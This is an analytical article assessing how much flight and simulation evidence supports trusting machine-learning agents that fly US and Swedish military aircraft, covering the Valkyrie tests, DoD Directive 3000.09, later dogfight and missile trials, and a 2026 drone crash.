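AACO has not published how many hours the finished version of its agents flew in simulation without a failure, which is the number to use in the rule of three. The agents had millions of simulated hours in total, far more than the rule requires for even the strictest standard here, but most of those hours don't count because the agents were still failing and changing as they trained.

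Even a large number of clean simulated hours would support only a conclusion about the simulator. If N is that number, and δ is the most by which the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one, then

real failure rate ≤ 3/N + δ

With δ at one failure in 1,000 hours, more computing soon stops helping:

| Clean simulated hours | Bound in the simulator, per 1,000 hours | Bound on the real rate, per 1,000 hours |
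|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 million | 0.003 | 1.003 |
| 100 million | 0.00003 | 1.00003 |

Any mistake in how the simulator models the engine, sensors or enemy is repeated in every run, so a hundred million runs average out random variation but don't correct the mistake.

Finding δ by counting real crashes would take as many flight hours as before, but a test team can instead measure quantities that vary continuously, which provides a lot of information in a few minutes of flight. Suppose the simulator predicts how much height the aircraft loses in a pull-up, and in 20 real pull-ups the prediction is never wrong by more than 25 metres. Engineers can then rerun the simulation with every pull-up losing 60 metres more height, and with worse delays and drag. If the agent still never hits the ground, the result holds for any aircraft whose differences from the simulator stay within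 those allowances.

Whether the errors stay within their allowances is partly a matter of judgement. All 20 pull-ups stayed within the allowance, but that count alone cannot rule out that up to 14 per cent of future ones will fall outside it. The engineers are confident mainly because they understand why an aircraft loses height, and none of the known causes could add another 35 metres. This reasoning is good for dives like those they flew, but much weaker for dives that are faster or begin upside down.

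Simulated hours can therefore strongly support the claim that the agent flies the aircraft safely, because engineers can measure an airframe. They can moderately support claims about the safeguards, since the real software can run on the ground. They give the least support to claims about combat. Search doubts that anyone can reproduce sensor performance exactly while sensors and software keep changing, and calls a rigid attempt to do so "a losing strategy". An intelligent enemy is even harder to model, because it will look for whatever the simulator left out.

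Search presents Tunnel, a small open-source training program in which a user can change the sensors, the task or the threat within days. The agent has to fly a simulated F-16 down a corridor about a mile and a half long without touching the walls. Tunnel can reveal weaknesses with little effort, but it can't prove that an agent is safe in combat. A weakness found in a crude simulator is still worth checking in a better one. The bound above applies to a record without failures, so it doesn't make discovered failures less useful.

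### How well it fights

The August flight yielded no published score, and even a perfect one would need careful interpretation. When Heron's agent beat a human pilot 5–0 in 2020, the result showed with 95 per cent confidence only that its true win rate against that pilot, in that simulator, was at least 55 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that each fight is an independent draw from the same set, which won't hold if opponents study the agent. If they discover that it always breaks left when a missile approaches, its earlier wins become much weaker evidence of how it will do in later fights. A useful trial would let skilled pilots fight the same agent repeatedly, with recordings to study in between, and report whether its win rate falls. The published accounts of the Valkyrie don't describe such a trial.

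### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original in November 2012, and the department most recently updated it in January 2023, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). That update was six months old when the Valkyrie flew.

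The directive probably didn't govern the flights. It exempts unarmed platforms, and the August weapons were simulated. Research flights also come before either point at which the directive requires senior officials to approve a weapon. They must approve it before formal development and again before "fielding", which the directive defines to exclude tests and experiments.

Its requirements are still a useful standard for judging whether the agents can be trusted in service, because an armed successor would have to meet them. They include "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures.

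| Requirement in the directive | Public evidence from the Valkyrie |
|---|---|
| Tests against adaptive adversaries | Simulated opponents whose behaviour is unpublished |
| Analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour | People watched for it in flight, and the team explained one series of rolls afterwards |
| Clear feedback to operators on the system's status | Before the first flight, the remote pilot had no direct sign that the agent was flying |
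| Proof that software changes have not weakened critical safety features | None |
| Proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system | None, though teams did this on the X-62 |

The directive gives no failure rate, number of hours or confidence level. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but leaves the numbers for others to set. This flexibility is defensible because a drone that jams radar and one that fires missiles shouldn't need the same threshold. But two reviewers could disagree about whether the same test record was sufficient, and the directive gives them no way to settle it.

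If an operator selects each target, or a particular group such as one flight of enemy aircraft, the department classes the weapon as semi-autonomous and it needs no senior approval. If the agent can select and attack targets by itself after activation, the weapon usually needs that approval. The testing rules apply in both cases. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing rules.

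The Department of Defense also defines failure broadly, to include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys. By this definition, an agent that follows its training perfectly but chases a decoy has failed, and so has a system whose pilot misreads a display and switches off a working agent. But minimising failures doesn't mean making a weapon so cautious that it never attacks.

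A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the government had still not published a new version in late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese news agency report based on The Washington Post. The 2023 text was therefore still the latest public version. Just Security's July commentary, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for using the update to tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

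Congress may also write some of the requirements into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would make the existing review process a legal requirement, set testing criteria, and create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). It would also require the department to report incidents to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

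A repository of that kind would have shown how often someone or something had to switch the agent off, which is the most basic question about the Valkyrie. The public might still not have known, but members of Congress could at least have calculated a rate.

The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking these weapons, but the Arms Control Association reports that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Testing against adaptive opponents in realistic conditions is expensive, so a legal standard may not produce much evidence if the office lacks the staff to apply it.

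International rules could end up weaker than the American ones. 谭 reports that on the last day of a round of United Nations talks in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats had clauses deleted from a non-binding text. The clauses would have required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

### Unfamiliar manoeuvres and old evidence

Hamilton, the Air Force's AI test chief, said in January 2024 that the Valkyrie had proved to be "a great test bed", Demarest reports. The public record supports that, since the squadron flew a learned controller on it twice, four weeks apart. Hamilton wanted crews to give the aircraft freedom partly because some current methods "may not be the most efficient". This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing agents and pilots on the same task, and the Air Force has released no such comparison from the Valkyrie.

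None of this is a claim that the agents were ready for war. Hamilton insisted that autonomy had to "empower the decision-maker", and Brown wanted the Air Force to understand AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Bowers said that testing AI requires both new and traditional techniques. They disagree with more cautious researchers mostly about what should happen next and how quickly.

Hobbs and colleagues consider insufficient verification evidence one of the main obstacles to flying neural networks on full-sized aircraft. Search agrees that the evidence is thin. Even the X-62, he writes, flew without real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative adversaries. But he is at least as worried about delay. DARPA's flights involved dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning, and training an agent for them could take years, though one team did it in six months. He believes that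 American air superiority is at risk for the first time in over sixty years. Someone who shares that belief will accept thinner evidence than someone who doesn't, even if they agree on the numbers in this section.

Comparison with human pilots gives only limited support to the case for faster use. An air force trusts a new fighter pilot after a few hundred hours, not 300,000 failure-free ones, but instructors have watched generations of people learn to fly and know how they tend to go wrong. The Dutch team's network became erratic because a clock had counted higher than usual, which doesn't happen to human pilots.

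If a thousand drones run the same weights, every hour they fly is evidence about the same agent. The hours of a thousand pilots can't be pooled this way. But the drones also share every flaw, so an enemy who finds a dangerous habit in the network can use it against all of them, whereas a pilot's dangerous habit endangers only one aircraft.

Retraining divides a fleet's flight record among software versions. If the fleet flies 3,000 hours a month and engineers issue a new version every month, each version flies only enough hours to show, at best, a loss rate below one in 1,000 hours. Evidence from older versions is still useful, particularly when the change is small, but there is no accepted way to measure how useful. The directive requires both rapid reprogramming and new tests after changes, which conflict unless most of the retesting is automatic.

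The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, offer a partial solution. They call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, so an air force can extend its trust one task at a time. Trusting an agent to cruise at high altitude over the sea, with a working cut-off and nobody nearby, takes little more evidence than the Valkyrie team could have collected in a few dozen flights. Trusting one to manoeuvre within 1,000 feet of a crewed fighter takes far more. For an agent that chooses what to shoot at, the 2023 flights provide no starting figure, because the agent's published commands only steered the aircraft.

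## Later flights with live opponents, real sensors and real weapons

For the August 2023 Valkyrie flight, the Air Force simulated the opponents, the sensors and the weapons. Later tests with other aircraft have used live opponents, real sensors and real weapons, but none of the American and Swedish tests described here combined all three. In tests against crewed jets, trained agents flew aircraft with a pilot on board who could take over. Uncrewed aircraft have fired real missiles, but the Air Force has not said whether a trained agent was flying them.

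Companies and reporters use "AI" and "autonomous" for both rules-based and machine-learning software. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Daniela Rus of MIT explains that in rules-based autonomy, experts write out what the aircraft should do in "if-then" form. Machine learning suits conditions that change too quickly for anyone to write robust rules. Either kind can fly a route or carry out a pilot's order, so you can't tell from watching a drone do these things which kind it carries.

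The table includes two prototypes of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A.

| Test | Opponent | Source of the opponent's position | Weapon | Trained agent flying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valkyrie, August 2023 | Simulated | Simulation | Simulated | Yes |
| X-62, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data link from the F-16 | None reported | Yes |
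| Gripen E, June 2025 | Crewed Gripen D | Sensors | None reported | Yes |
| Valkyries with crewed fighters, 2025 | Simulated combat | Not published | Not published | Not stated |
| X-62, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | Infrared sensor | None reported | Probably |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Digital | Simulation | Inert missile | Not stated |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Digital | Simulation | Missile | Not stated |

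### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023, a month after the second Valkyrie flight, DARPA's ACE programme flew the X-62 against a human-piloted F-16. According to Kohler, the team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

If that was their combined closing speed, they closed 2,000 feet every 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who saw the agent turn the wrong way at that distance would have had little time to switch it off and steer clear. The X-62 also had code to help prevent mid-air collisions among its safety trips, according to TWZ. The Valkyrie's published list includes no such automatic safeguard.

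Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, and a speaker in DARPA's video said that the agents broke none of the training rules that human pilots follow. Both statements are more specific than anything the Air Force has released about the Valkyrie. But Kohler does not mention whether an automatic trip ever activated, and without the number of engagements, nobody outside the programme can estimate a rate of disengagements or rule violations.

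Neither Kohler nor TWZ reports who won. The only win rate in TWZ's article comes from Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, who said the company's agent won 99.9 per cent of its engagements. Measuring a loss rate of about one in 1,000 takes thousands of fights, and the X-62 had made 21 test flights for the whole programme, so Tseng's figure must come mostly from simulation.

The agent didn't have to find the real F-16 it fought, as it might with an enemy that doesn't broadcast its position. TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* reports that the two jets exchanged data the entire time. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's manager, told TWZ that the plan had always been to use a data link "to pass state information". Unlike the Valkyrie flights, the dogfights had an opponent who could react in unplanned ways and a real risk of collision.

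The following May, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62 while the software chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour, according to *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024). Kendall had told senators beforehand that a pilot would be aboard to watch the system. The ride showed that he accepted the risk with that backup, but not that he would approve the agent to fly alone. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in DARPA's video that no civil or military process existed for certifying machine learning agents in flight-critical systems.

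### The Gripen flights beyond visual range

AACO's agents were intended to fight beyond visual range, unlike ACE's dogfighters. The closest public equivalent with a live opponent took place in Sweden. Saab (2025) announced that its Gripen E fighter had handed control to Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, on three flights. Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) dates the first flight to 28 May 2025 and the third to 3 June, and reports that a safety pilot was on standby. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, citing Helsing's website, reports that the company trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, which places it in the same broad family as the Valkyrie's agents.

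On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. The target was tracked using sensor data, according to a Saab statement quoted by Breaking Defense. Saab said the team varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle between the aircraft, and sometimes switched off the command-and-control data. These variations are useful because an agent that has memorized one kind of engagement should do worse when the starting conditions change or it loses some of its information. Saab did not publish Centaur's results for any of them.

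Accounts differ on how much authority the agent had over weapons. Saab said that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire", which describes advice that the pilot could ignore. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued "fire commands", which could suggest that the agent itself launched weapons. Saab's wording is more likely to be accurate because the company built the aircraft and took part in the tests. Neither account describes a missile launch.

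Saab and Helsing planned to analyse the flight data, train the agent further and fly it again that year, so any results from the first three flights would apply to an early version of the agent.

### Steering by an infrared sensor

In April 2026 the Test Pilot School flew the X-62 in a project called Have Heat, in which an agent used data from an infrared pod to steer the aircraft towards a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts on eight flights. The T-38 was crewed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

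An infrared sensor is harder to fly by than a data link. It detects heat without sending out a signal, so it doesn't give the aircraft away and radio jamming doesn't affect it. But it measures the direction of a target much better than its distance. One way to estimate distance is to move sideways and see how far the direction shifts:

distance = sideways movement / tan(shift)

If an aircraft moves 1,000 metres and the direction to a stationary target shifts by 2 degrees, the target is 28.6 kilometres away. If the measured shift could be off by 0.2 degrees, the target could be anywhere from 26.0 to 31.8 kilometres away. The distance to a moving target is harder to calculate because the target's own motion also shifts the direction. In the 2023 dogfights, the F-16 could transmit its position. Lockheed Martin has not said how the Have Heat agent obtained the distance to the T-38.

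The company also reports the number of intercepts, 27, but not the number of attempts. If there were only 27 attempts, the true success rate in those conditions is, with 95 per cent confidence, at least about 90 per cent. If there were 40, the agent succeeded only 68 per cent of the time. There is also no published account of how hard the T-38's crew tried to get away, and a target that flies straight is far easier to intercept than one that turns.

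Lockheed Martin calls the software an "AI agent" and lists training as part of the test cycle, but does not name the training method. The agents the company flew on the X-62 in 2025 to dodge simulated missiles had learned in simulation, so the Have Heat agent probably had too. Kohler describes the agent as directing the aircraft from live sensor data, but does not discuss who could override it. The X-62 has carried safety pilots in its other agent tests, so it presumably did for Have Heat as well.

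A parallel project that month, Have Holidays, used the X-62 to test safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. Bowers and Thomas had recommended adjustable limits after finding that the Valkyrie's built-in cut-off was hard to change. Kohler doesn't connect the project to their recommendation, and other engineers could easily have had the same idea independently.

The Air Force is also putting agents in more ordinary fighters. It is modifying six F-16s under a project called VENOM, and an agent first controlled one in July 2026. A test pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent, Executive Gov reports. The agents come from DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which trained them through thousands of hours of simulation, and DARPA declined to name the contractors behind them, according to Aerospace America. An official told the magazine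 that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on combat AI had used "some kind of simulation" in place of what a human pilot experiences. The VENOM agents must demonstrate basic flying before they move on to harder scenarios, so the project has not yet produced combat results.

### Drones under a fighter pilot's command

In 2023 Elder flew beside the Valkyrie but could not communicate with it. Two years later, pilots in an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries from the air during a training event at Eglin, according to AFRL's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (2025). The 40th Flight Test Squadron, which had flown AACO's agents, also ran this test. It put real crewed fighters and drones in simulated combat situations, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming*.

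Neither AFRL nor the Air Force mentions AACO or a trained network in these accounts. Both call the drones "semi-autonomous", a term that could also describe a Valkyrie flying on the conventional autopilot it had before 2023. The test is good evidence that a fighter pilot can manage two drones while flying, but it can't be counted as another flight of the 2023 agents unless the Air Force confirms they were on board. The Air Force also hasn't said whether the fighter pilots could cut off the drones' software or only a ground crew could.

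The CCA prototypes reached a similar stage in autumn 2026. In September, the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed jets, with teaming trials still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In early October, an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). According to the Air Force's release, software on the drone interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and a simulated combat mission (曾, 2026, *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*).

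Reports of these flights do not establish what kind of software flew the aircraft. When the YFQ-44A made its first flight in October 2025, Anduril's Jason Levin said that there was "no operator with a stick and throttle" (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). That rules out remote control, but the software could still have followed instructions written by programmers. Northrop Grumman reported a "fully autonomous" flight of its self-funded YFQ-48A prototype in October 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). The aircraft taxied, took off, manoeuvred and landed, all of which conventional flight software can do.

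On the prototypes, one program, called flight autonomy, keeps the aircraft in the air and takes it from place to place, while another, called mission autonomy, handles the tactical task. On one sortie in February 2026, the YFQ-44A's flight autonomy took it to the test area. Shield AI's program, Hivemind, then ran a set of mission tasks, and Anduril's own program repeated them, Aerospace America reports. A trained network would most naturally belong in the mission software, but many of the other parts there could be hand-written. Neither company's share of learned code is public.

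### Real missiles and digital targets

The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in the Air Force's first live-fire test of a CCA, which it announced in July 2026. The missile was inert and the target was digital, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The YFQ-42A followed in November over the China Lake range, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). Its target was also digital, according to Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026).

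An AIM-120 first steers by information from the launching aircraft, then switches on its own small radar for the final approach. That radar cannot detect a digital target, so the shots could show that the missile separated cleanly, and perhaps that the aircraft passed it the right data, but not that it would hit a target. Drones from other countries had already hit real targets. Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile, and that Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 in December 2025. Rogoway does not say whether a trained network flew either drone.

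Before the first shot, the team flew the YFQ-44A with inert missiles to check its handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Even without a target, real launches can reveal errors in the missile models that agents train with, because engineers can measure how far the missile flies. The Air Force has not published how far either missile flew.

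The Air Force stated that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White said that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the human authorises the shot and the aircraft carries out the remaining steps, such as passing target data to the missile and releasing it. They conflict if a pilot can set the parameters well in advance and the software then chooses the moment or the target. White did not say which arrangement he meant, and the difference matters for the approval that Pentagon policy requires.

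The Air Force's account of the July shot also doesn't mention machine learning. A short script could carry out the launch steps, so the shot adds nothing to the evidence on trained agents.

### The crash of April 2026

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert, interrupting these flights. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt but the aircraft was a "total loss". According to Defense One (2026), a joint investigation by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 21 May with corrected software.

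Errors in the calculated weight and centre of gravity matter most near the ground. If the aircraft is 10 per cent heavier than the autopilot has calculated, it produces only 91 per cent of the lift it needs at the planned take-off speed and wing angle, and it has to go about 5 per cent faster to make up the difference. If the centre of gravity is further back than calculated, the nose responds more strongly to each movement of the control surfaces, so a correction of the usual size can be too large. General Atomics has not said how large the errors were or in which direction.

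David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft business, told Trimble that the fault lay in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Nobody has attributed it to a trained network, and a wrong figure for weight is an ordinary software error. The crash is therefore not evidence against learned controllers, but it is a warning about the software they depend on. AACO's agents also relied on a conventional flight computer, and a fault in it could cause the loss of the aircraft however well the agents performed. Firing a missile instantly changes an aircraft's weight and balance, so General Atomics had good reason to fix these calculations before the November shot.

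Soon after the crash, a company spokesman said that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*. That may well be true of the safeguards for people on the ground, but the aircraft was wrecked, so a statement that safeguards worked does not show that a flight ended safely. The Air Force used similar words about the Valkyrie in 2023.

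### What passed on from the Valkyrie

In one version of the July 2023 press release, Hamilton predicted that the agents' skills would be "immediately transferrable" to the CCA programme. More than three years later, no Air Force or company account of the prototypes' flights mentions an AACO agent on board.

DARPA reports that Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, is now deputy programme manager for both VENOM and AIR. AIR is pursuing combat beyond visual range with several aircraft at once, which is much the same goal Wilson described for AACO in 2022. VENOM "informs" the CCA programme, according to the U.S. Air Force's *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*. Wilson's experience presumably shaped how AIR trains and tests its agents, but DARPA hasn't said whether he brought any of AACO's networks, rewards or simulator settings with him.

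AFRL's *AUTONOMOUS AIRCRAFT EXPERIMENT (AAx)* credits the flight campaign that included the Valkyrie with helping to shape investment and transition decisions for CCA autonomy. The campaign also included the Mako and the Avenger, which flew Skyborg's software, so this credit can't be assigned to AACO's two announced flights. Influencing such decisions is also a much weaker form of transfer than handing over a working agent. AFRL continues to fly its own drones, and *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming* (Singsit, 2026) reports a flight of another one, the XQ-67A, in Nevada.

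Shield AI provides a clearer link between learned combat agents and the CCA prototypes. The company bought Heron Systems, whose agent won DARPA's simulated dogfights in 2020, and its Hivemind software later flew the X-62 and, in February 2026, the YFQ-44A. But Hivemind is a product name that can cover very different programs, so its use on both aircraft doesn't establish that the dogfighting network, or any network, controlled the YFQ-44A.

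The way the Air Force buys CCA software makes an immediate transfer seem less likely. It is using a common government-owned architecture so that different companies' programs can run on different aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* names RTX Collins and Shield AI as the mission autonomy suppliers. Stassis reports that the Air Force opened the work to a competition among six companies in June 2026 and aims to choose one by summer 2027. A government laboratory's agent would probably have to reach the aircraft through one of those suppliers. That could have happened without an announcement, since the companies and the Air Force have reasons to keep combat software secret.
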